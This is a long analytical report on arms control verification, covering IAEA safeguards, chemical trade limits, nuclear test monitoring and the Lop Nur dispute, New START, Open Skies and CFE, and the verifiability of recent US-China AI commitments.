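Other governments singled out Germany, Iraq and Iran for inspection because they distrusted those countries. Most arms control treaties have the opposite problem, because some of the states that most worry members never join or accept less verification than the rest. Members have found ways to work around this. The IAEA inspects states at several levels, depending on what each has agreed to. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention limit their trade with states outside it. A worldwide network monitors for nuclear explosions, even though the treaty it was built to verify has never entered into force.

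### Levels of nuclear safeguards

NPT members without nuclear weapons sign comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA that cover all their peaceful nuclear material. To check a state's declaration, inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh and measure material, and put seals and cameras on anything that should stay undisturbed until the next visit. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

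India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They accept safeguards only on the items listed in particular agreements, typically a reactor and its fuel that a foreign supplier sold on that condition. In 2006 India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, finished or under construction, under safeguards and to keep the other eight outside. Inspectors can tell whether fuel has gone missing from a safeguarded reactor. They have no right to inspect the other eight, and India would break no safeguards agreement by making plutonium for bombs in them.

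The Additional Protocol is optional. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and activities that need not involve nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. According to the IAEA, 144 states had protocols in force by 30 June 2025, 138 of them alongside comprehensive agreements. The other six are India and the five recognised nuclear powers, which offer for inspection only what they choose.

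The table groups the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024 by what it could conclude about them. The figures come from the IAEA and from a breakdown by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| What the state has accepted | States | What the IAEA could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, full evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
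| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | Nothing |
| Agreements on listed items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The listed items stayed in peaceful use |
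| Nuclear powers' voluntary agreements | 5 | Material under safeguards at ten selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

Three more NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force, so the agency could conclude nothing about them either.

The difference between "all" and "declared" nuclear material is the difference between a complete declaration and a merely correct one. Suppose one state in twenty has a secret weapons programme, and nine such programmes in ten are at undeclared sites. If inspectors find 90 per cent of the violations at declared sites and look nowhere else, a clean report lowers the chance of a secret programme only from 5 per cent to 4.6. If the Additional Protocol gives them an even chance of finding an undeclared site as well, a clean report lowers it to 2.4 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and the even chance may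 be generous.)

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the states most worth checking can decline it. But declining is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because states also decline on principle or because they have almost nothing to inspect. Brazil, for example, has long argued that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking others for more access. Brazil and Argentina have also inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since the early 1990s.

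The outdated small quantities protocol shows how a gap can grow after a treaty has been signed. It was meant to spare states with hardly any nuclear material from inspections, and it suspended most of the IAEA's rights to information and access. The IAEA's board revised the text in 2005 but could not force states to adopt the new version. Saudi Arabia kept the old one until the end of 2024, while it was building its first research reactor. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.

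According to the same statement, 75 states received the full conclusion for 2025 and 63 were still under evaluation. The agency's conclusions about a state can also weaken without any change in the state's legal obligations. The agency again could not reach the full conclusion for Ukraine, because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. It could not reach any conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities.

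### Cutting outsiders off from chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, took effect on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. Its inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cannot enter the factories of a state that stays out. But members can refuse to supply that state with chemicals, and the convention requires them to refuse for the chemicals of most concern. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them.

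| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons, and chemicals with almost no other use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Banned from 29 April 1997 |
| 2: ingredients with modest commercial uses, and some toxic chemicals | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and to make mustard gas | Government end-use certificate at first; banned from 29 April 2000 |
| 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics; triethanolamine, used in cosmetics | Government end-use certificate, no ban |

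In an end-use certificate, the buyer's government promises that the chemical will not go into weapons or on to another country, and states the quantity and who will use it. The convention required its members to consider tougher rules on Schedule 3 after five years, but they have never agreed on a ban. A ban on Schedule 3 would have cost their exporters much more than the ban on Schedule 2 did. Members softened the Schedule 2 ban in 2000 by exempting weak mixtures and consumer goods.

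A trade limit can keep ingredients from a would-be producer even if it never persuades him to join. Whether it persuades him depends on what he gives up by joining. Let T be the value of the trade a state loses by staying out, J the cost of declarations and inspections, and W the value it sees in keeping a chemical weapons option. If nothing else matters, joining pays when

T > J + W

With T = 3 and J = 1, a state with no interest in chemical weapons joins, but a state with W = 20 does not, and it would still not join if the trade penalty were doubled.

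The clearest sign that the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on trade with non-members had an effect comes from the United States, which helped write the convention but had still not ratified it in April 1997. American chemical companies lobbied hard for ratification. Their trade association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, about 1 per cent of the industry's total. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect. The companies had an interest in choosing a large figure, and the senators had other reasons to hurry, including a seat on the OPCW's first executive council. But the trade limits gave the companies a reason to support a treaty that would open their plants to foreign inspectors.

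Evidence from the other latecomers is weaker. If the ban on Schedule 2 trade had pushed states to join, we would expect a rush before it took effect in April 2000. Eight states joined in the whole of 1999, and six in the first four months of 2000 (Azerbaijan, Colombia, Eritrea, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Yugoslavia). Another six joined later that year and four in 2001. The deadline could have had a small effect, or a few parliaments may have happened to finish their work at about the same time. In late 2003, when the OPCW had roughly 155 members, it began a campaign that offered governments legal and technical help, and by the end of 2009 it had 188. Many of the new members were small countries that imported few Schedule 2 chemicals, so this help probably mattered more to them than the threat to their trade.

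The trade ban has not brought in the states with the strongest military reasons to stay out. Egypt refuses to join while Israel remains outside the NPT, Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it, and North Korea has neither signed nor ratified it. Syria stayed out for thirteen years under the ban. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Taiwan says it follows the convention's rules but cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so the ban penalises companies in its large chemical industry.

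### Monitoring before the test ban takes effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans underground nuclear explosions, which the 1963 treaty did not. It enters into force only when all 44 listed states with nuclear weapons or nuclear technology have ratified it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that by November 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, including 35 of the 44. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

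The negotiators wanted the monitoring system ready on the day the treaty took effect, so the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to build it. The commission, usually called CTBTO after the future organisation, has run the network provisionally for more than two decades. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 and 14 certified laboratories out of 16, which together make up 91 per cent of the planned facilities. At the end of 2025, another eight stations were complete but awaiting certification, and work had not started on thirteen others.

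More than half of the certified stations are seismic and record shaking in the ground. Eleven detect sound in the oceans, where it travels very far, and 54 detect low-frequency sound in the air. The other 73 sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of a sealed underground explosion. Xenon is valuable evidence because neither earthquakes nor large chemical explosions produce it. But nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it, so analysts have to learn the normal background and use the winds to work out where a sample came from.

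The plan places stations in 89 countries. About a hundred signatories therefore host none, but this hardly matters because signals from an explosion cross borders. The absence of India and North Korea is more awkward. India withdrew from the planned network in 1996 when it rejected the treaty, and North Korea has never taken part. Pakistan is included in the plan but has not let the commission put its stations into operation.

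North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were a good trial of whether the network could work without the host's cooperation. The first was the hardest to detect, because its yield was below 1,000 tonnes of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's, and the network was far from finished. More than twenty seismic stations still recorded it. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, so analysts can often tell them apart by the mixture of waves. Two weeks after the test, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected xenon, and the winds were consistent with a source in North Korea. In 2009 the stations recorded a larger explosion but found no xenon that they could tie to it. After the 2013 test, stations in the region took about eight weeks to detect xenon.

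The network detected every test that North Korea declared, including those that released no identifiable gas. Detection was easier because North Korea announced the tests and used the same mountain each time. A state that wanted to keep a small test secret would not announce it or return to a known test site.

Russia's withdrawal of ratification in November 2023 did not interrupt this work. Russia said it was matching the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 planned facilities, and the last of the 32 went into service in December 2023. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia was still running its stations and sending the data to Vienna. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test first. According to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, the Russian envoy in Vienna, Mikhail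 Ulyanov, warned that Moscow would take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or anybody else resumed testing.

### The dispute over Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes Floyd's reply of 6 February that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the alleged date. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that China had muffled it by setting it off in a large underground chamber. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything else. China called the charge an excuse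 for the United States to resume testing.

Floyd then confirmed that there had been signals but described them differently. According to CTBTO (2026), the network had detected two very small events, twelve seconds apart. His two statements are compatible because recording a tremor is much easier than identifying its cause. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller. Floyd said no one could confidently determine their cause from the data alone.

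The coordinates he gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If the coordinates are accurate, one explosion cannot have caused both events. But location estimates for such weak events can be off by tens of kilometres, so the distance does not refute Yeaw.

A rough calculation shows why the chamber matters. For explosions packed tightly into hard rock, seismologists have used the relation

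m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes. When the United States tried muffling in 1966, with a nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi, the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been. The same reduction at Lop Nur would turn 5 tonnes into nearly 400, enough for a meaningful weapons experiment. The estimate is shaky, because the formula rests on much larger explosions and the rock at Lop Nur is not salt. Still, the same small tremor fits a mining-sized blast or a nuclear test dozens of times more powerful, and the magnitude alone cannot separate them.

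The network could therefore rule out an ordinary test of more than 500 tonnes and give other governments a record to check the American account against. It could not confirm or refute a small, muffled test. In April Floyd acknowledged that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below its threshold, according to Rudaw. The United States has since tried to improve its own methods. On 30 September it imitated a muffled nuclear test by setting off chemical explosives underground, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

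The treaty provides for on-site inspections when a tremor might have been a nuclear test, but none can take place until the treaty is in force. If 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and hidden cavities. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

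Even with the treaty in force, an inspection in 2026 would have come too late for the best evidence. The form of xenon that inspectors most want to find loses half its radioactivity every five days, and the events were more than five years old when the United States published its charge. To get that evidence, the United States would have had to go to the council in the summer of 2020 and show other governments at least some of its data.

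### What members get that outsiders don't

NPT members without nuclear weapons are supposed to get easier access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries coordinate their rules, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the recognised nuclear powers and to states with safeguards on all their nuclear material. This gave members an advantage over outsiders until 2008, when the group exempted India at American urging and let it trade without giving up its bombs. The exemption brought more Indian reactors under safeguards, but it also showed other governments that a state can stay out of the treaty long enough to be offered better terms.

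A state that accepts the Additional Protocol can be rewarded with simpler routine inspections once the IAEA has reached the full conclusion about it. Spent reactor fuel, for instance, can't be used in a bomb until somebody separates out the plutonium. If inspectors are satisfied that the state has no hidden plant for this, they can check the fuel about once a year instead of every three months. By JAEA's count, 71 of the 75 states with the full conclusion had simplified inspections in 2024. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year running, and its government treats it as a mark of prestige. A state with no reactors has few inspections to cut, so the prospect of simpler ones gives it little reason to accept the protocol.

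Chemical companies in member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention keep access to one another's markets, and this benefit has grown as more states have joined. In 1997 a non-member could still buy from many other non-members, and members risked losing customers to those suppliers. The convention now has more than 190 members, so the few remaining non-members have almost nobody to buy Schedule 2 chemicals from legally, and members lose hardly any sales by not supplying them. A trade restriction is therefore weakest when a treaty is new and most needs to attract members, unless the main producers are among the first to join, as most were in this case.

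In return for taking part, signatories to the test-ban treaty receive the monitoring stations' recordings and analysis from Vienna, along with training and equipment, and 22 of them have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. These benefits are worth a good deal to a small island state but much less to the United States, which has its own worldwide system. According to its annual report, the CTBTO had collected 84 per cent of its dollar contributions for 2025 by the end of that year, compared with 95 per cent a year earlier. One large contributor paying late could explain most of the fall, so it may not reflect a wider loss of enthusiasm for funding the network.

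The data go to every signatory, whether or not it has ratified. The United States and China have received them for decades without accepting on-site inspections, and Russia kept its access after withdrawing its ratification. Sharing the data has kept stations running in countries that might otherwise have closed them, but it gives those governments no reason to ratify. The chemical convention is stricter. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Israeli companies face the same limits as companies from a state that never signed.

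## What happens to verification when a party stops taking part

States often withdraw from verification in stages. They turn away inspectors first, then withhold data, and quit the treaty years later or never. In 2023, Russia stopped sending the United States data under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It also revoked its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty that year, but kept its monitoring stations running. At each stage, the other parties must decide how much to keep doing for a state that no longer reciprocates. They have faced this decision under New START, the Open Skies treaty on observation flights, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

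### How New START's checks stopped

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how inspections depended on declared data. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads, how many were on land-based and submarine missiles, and how many were at each base. Between declarations, it notified the other side when a missile went into or came out of storage, since that changed the count. Inspectors arriving at a base received the number of warheads on each deployed missile there, then chose one missile to check, as under START. Without the declared numbers,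 they would have had nothing to compare their own count with.

The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. By June 2022 the United States was ready to resume, but in August Russia refused an American inspection. Russia said Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from getting visas and flights, which Washington denied. The treaty let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection, and Russia applied this exemption to all its sites at once. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the State Department called this a misuse of the provision and also accused Russia of failing to reschedule a cancelled meeting of the treaty's disputes commission within 45 days.

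President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, and formal notice followed a week later. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* says his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. Better inspection procedures would have met neither condition. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

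The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the steps Washington took in response. On 30 March, it withheld its own data after confirming that Russia would send none. From 1 June, it also stopped notifying Russia of changes to its missiles, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld measurements from missile tests. It kept announcing missile launches and major exercises in advance, as separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 require. Those notices make it less likely that somebody will mistake a test for an attack, so stopping them would have endangered both countries.

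On 15 May, the United States published its totals anyway: 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) noted that the official table's column for Russia contained only the words "Not provided". Washington was still withholding most of its data, including figures for individual bases. The Arms Control Association reported that in June Washington was planning to publish the totals twice a year.

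### Did both sides stay within the limits?

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Earlier that year it had declared 1,474. Such changes are ordinary, because the count falls when a submarine goes in for long repairs and rises when it returns. An ordinary change could therefore carry Russia over the limit, and after the suspension nobody outside Russia would have a number to show it.

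A rough calculation gives an idea of how fast the old figure lost its value. Suppose the total typically changes by 40 warheads between one declaration and the next, and that each change is independent of the last. By the treaty's expiry Russia had missed six declarations, which makes the uncertainty about 40 × √6, or roughly 100 warheads. (The 40 is invented. Repairs end and submarines go back to sea, so some of the changes cancel out and the true uncertainty from this source is probably smaller.)

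The US State Department's judgment in its report for 2024 is consistent with an error of this size. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits. It also thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not certify that Russia was complying, yet it found no threat to American security. This level of confidence would have met the 1970s standard of adequate verification, but not the Reagan administration's stricter one.

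The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States' suspicion of a small excess came from national technical means. These work much better for some limits than for others. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists, expected that each side could still check the limits of 700 and 800 from outside, since silos, submarines and bombers are large. It expected confidence in the warhead limit, which satellites cannot check, to erode.

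Independent estimates cannot settle whether Russia is still within New START's limits. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". Yet they also estimate that it has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596, which is over the warhead limit even without bombers. They explain that their figures differ from the treaty's because they count about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. That does not explain why the missile total is over the limit. Most likely, they assume a few per cent too many warheads on some missiles. While New START was working, they could use the declared totals to infer how many warheads each type of missile carried. They expect confidence in such estimates to keep falling without new data.

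UNDEF's *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) summarises the same team's figures for the United States, which are 400 warheads on land-based missiles and 970 on submarines. Adding one for each deployed bomber brings the total to a little over 1,400, which is close to what Washington declared in 2023 and well within the limit.

### After the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same. He did not offer to bring back inspections or data exchanges. President Trump told a reporter the idea sounded good, but the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then turned the offer down, calling New START badly negotiated and saying he wanted a new treaty that included China. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told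 parliament that Russia's restraint would continue "only if the United States does not surpass the established limits", as Höller reported for Defense News.

Accounts differ on whether the two governments had an informal understanding. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had made a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Later in February, an American official denied knowing of any "gentlemen's agreement", according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source who said there was no dialogue between Moscow and Washington.

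Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that even a firm informal agreement to keep New START's limits would have left a problem, because the limits mean little without the treaty's definitions of what counted as a deployed weapon. Each government can now decide for itself, for instance, whether Russia's Oreshnik missile counts as intercontinental. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 also lacked agreed definitions.

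How quickly either side could exceed the old limits depends on the weapon. Crews could load bombers within hours or days. Refitting submarines would take months because each has to return to port. Changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take years. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The US Navy closed four launch tubes on each submarine to comply with New START. Congress has already provided $62 million to reopen them, which would take months at least. Lewis expects submarines to start going out with more warheads, and notes that the Russians won't know if they do.

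The expiry also reduced what American legislators learn. When the Senate approved New START, it required the government to report every year on how the treaty was working, to certify that American satellites could monitor Russian compliance, and to warn senators of any sign that Russia meant to break out of the treaty. NTI notes that these duties applied only while the treaty was in force, and wants Congress to restore them by law.

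Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on that sentence in 1985. The declaration did not bring back limits, inspections or data exchanges, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

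### Open Skies without its two largest members

The Open Skies treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, obliges each member to let the others photograph its territory from unarmed aircraft, up to a yearly quota. It does not limit weapons. A state that wants to fly gives at least 72 hours' notice and hands over its planned route on arrival. The host state checks the aircraft and its cameras beforehand and sends its own officers on the flight. It may ask for changes for flight safety, but it cannot close an area because it is secret. The photographs show objects about 30 centimetres across, which is enough detail to tell a tank from a lorry, and any other member can buy a copy.

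The best American satellites capture more than the Open Skies flights did, so the flights were mainly a supplement for the United States. They mattered more to members without such satellites, which received photographs they could show in public without revealing anyone's secret instruments. Even so, over the treaty's life the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

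The United States complained that Russia had closed parts of its territory. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. It also kept aircraft at least 10 kilometres from its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. In 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. European governments shared the complaint but thought partial access was better than none. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left on 22 November.

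After the United States left the treaty, Russia had to decide whether to stay. It could no longer photograph the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia and might share the pictures with Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not share them and that it could still fly over American bases in Europe. They answered that the treaty already covered both points. Russia was not satisfied, but waited to see whether the new American president, Joe Biden, would rejoin. It learned in May 2021 that he would not, and left on 18 December 2021, thirteen months after the United States.

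Ten weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. The flights would probably have added little warning, because commercial satellites had photographed the Russian build-up and the United States had been publicising its intelligence on it for months. But the photographs came from American companies and agencies, and the treaty was meant to keep smaller states from having to depend on such sources.

The Open Skies Treaty still has 32 members, 28 of which belong to NATO. They still meet in Vienna, allocate flight quotas and fly over one another's territory, though they could learn most of what the pictures show by asking an ally. The flights keep crews trained and cameras certified, and Germany had also just spent heavily on converting an airliner for them. The members' main reason for continuing is that Russia or the United States could rejoin a working treaty much more easily than governments could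 negotiate a new one. That is sensible as long as the flights stay cheap, but neither country has shown any sign of coming back.

### Sixteen years of the conventional forces treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, capped tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep up to 20,000 tanks there. Members exchanged detailed data every December and inspected one another's bases at short notice. Together they destroyed or converted more than 70,000 weapons.

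The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set limits for two alliances, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved within a year of the signing, which made those limits obsolete. In 1999 the treaty's members signed a revised version with limits for each country. NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova, while Russia complained that it was complying with a treaty designed for a Europe that no longer existed. On 12 December 2007 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and accepting inspectors.

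The NATO members went on sending Russia their data for nearly four years, hoping it would start taking part again, but talks on a new framework in 2010 and 2011 failed. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop carrying out its data and inspection obligations towards Russia. Its allies did the same, as did Georgia and Moldova. They all kept exchanging data and inspections with the other parties to the treaty. The United States also promised to tell Russia voluntarily about any significant change to US forces in Europe, much as it later published its warhead totals.

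The treaty then continued for twelve years with Russia, the party with the largest army, outside the verification system. Russia attended meetings until 2015. It withdrew completely on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty.

For most of that time, nobody was worried about the numerical limits. European armies had shrunk far below them after the Cold War to save money, so NATO gave up nothing by observing them. The limits also did not stop Russia from fighting Georgia in 2008 or attacking Ukraine in 2014. When Russia stopped taking part, the other members lost regular, detailed information about where Russian units were and what equipment they had. A separate political agreement, the Vienna Document, still provided a little of this information through a few inspections a year. In February 2022, Ukraine used that document to ask Russia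 to explain the troops near its border, and Russia did not answer.

### Does openness reward the party that stopped?

| Treaty | Who stopped first | What the others did next |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Russia refused inspectors in August 2022 | The United States sent notifications until June 2023 and published its totals |
| Open Skies | The United States left in November 2020 | Russia stayed 13 months; 32 members remain |
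| CFE | Russia suspended in December 2007 | NATO sent Russia data for almost four years, then only shared it with the rest |

Critics object that a state has no reason to disclose information if it receives the other side's anyway. Suppose a government values the other side's data at 3 and puts the harm from exposing its own forces at 2. It gains 1 by taking part if it has to give data to get data, but it gains the full 3 by staying closed if the data arrives regardless. Russia used this argument over Open Skies, and Republicans in Congress have used a version of it against Russia. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) wrote in January that Moscow had exploited New START while the treaty constrained the United States.

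The argument for withholding data holds only if doing so would bring the other side back. If exposure lowers the government's payoff by 5, it will stay closed whatever the others do. That seems to describe Russia better, since it did not resume inspections after NATO stopped sharing data with it in 2011 or after the United States did in 2023. It had not resumed them during the previous four years either, while NATO kept sharing data. Russia's conditions concerned Ukraine, NATO's enlargement and the British and French arsenals, and a database of American missiles was worth too little to outweigh them. Russia also learns a good deal about American forces from published budgets and congressional hearings.

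Openness can still benefit the party that practises it. The State Department said it published its totals because transparency among nuclear powers reduces misperception, miscalculation and "costly arms competitions" (Moscow Times, 2023). A Russian planner who believes the figure of 1,419 has less reason to prepare for 2,000, and he can compare the figure with what Russian satellites see. By publishing totals but withholding the details of each base, Washington kept most of this benefit and denied Russia the more useful data.

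A party can lose much more by keeping to a limit on its own than by publishing a number. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes the view that the United States would have been binding itself unilaterally, because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, also objects that nobody could have verified Putin's offer. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, answered this in the Senate, warning that if Washington began adding warheads, Russia could pull ahead in the arms race that followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. By her argument, the United States should keep to the limits for its own advantage even if Russia might be slightly over them.

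The American government objects mainly to what New START never covered, and less to Russian cheating. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department divides the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals into six blocks, long-range and shorter-range weapons for each country, and RFE/RL quotes him as saying that the treaty covered only two. This argument is stronger for the future than for 2026, because a one-year extension would have constrained the United States very little in relation to China. According to SIPRI figures reported in Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, China has about 620 warheads, 34 of them deployed, while the United States has roughly 1,770 deployed.

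### Why some limits last longer than the inspections

The United States and Russia stayed within New START's limits, or within a few warheads of them, for three years after the data stopped. Both governments had designed their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. Adding hundreds of warheads would have been slow, and the United States was confident that it would notice. The CFE limits lasted even longer without Russian data because hardly any government wanted more tanks until a major war began in Europe. Inspections had little to do with either result, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a limit would last if a government badly wanted to break it and could do so quickly and secretly.

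A government that has shut out inspectors may still tolerate some monitoring, as Iran did after 2021 at its declared enrichment plants. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's bases soon. One of its researchers has therefore proposed an agreement based on "cooperative technical means", in which states would help one another check their launchers and bombers with satellites and other remote sensors. This could restore confidence in the two limits that governments can already check fairly well from outside. But the number of warheads on each missile would remain as uncertain as it has been since Russia stopped admitting inspectors.

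## AI agreements between some states and not others

The United States and China opened a new official dialogue on AI in September 2026, but by the end of November they had agreed on very little that either government could check. Researchers have drafted much more ambitious agreements that would limit AI development, starting with these two countries. Such an agreement would need a way for members to verify one another's compliance and a policy towards states that stay out.

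### What Washington and Beijing have settled

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, they set up an AI dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and held its first session. A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The quoted passages don't define an incident or require either side to report one.

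On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In Shenzhen he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

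The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Bessent on CNBC, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it. Its scope is also unclear, because in the remarks quoted by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

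Verifying the military promise would be very hard even if both governments wrote it down. A missile looks the same on radar whether the decision to launch came from a person or a program. An inspector in a command post might see an officer approve each strike but could not tell whether the officer had considered it or accepted the computer's recommendation without thought.

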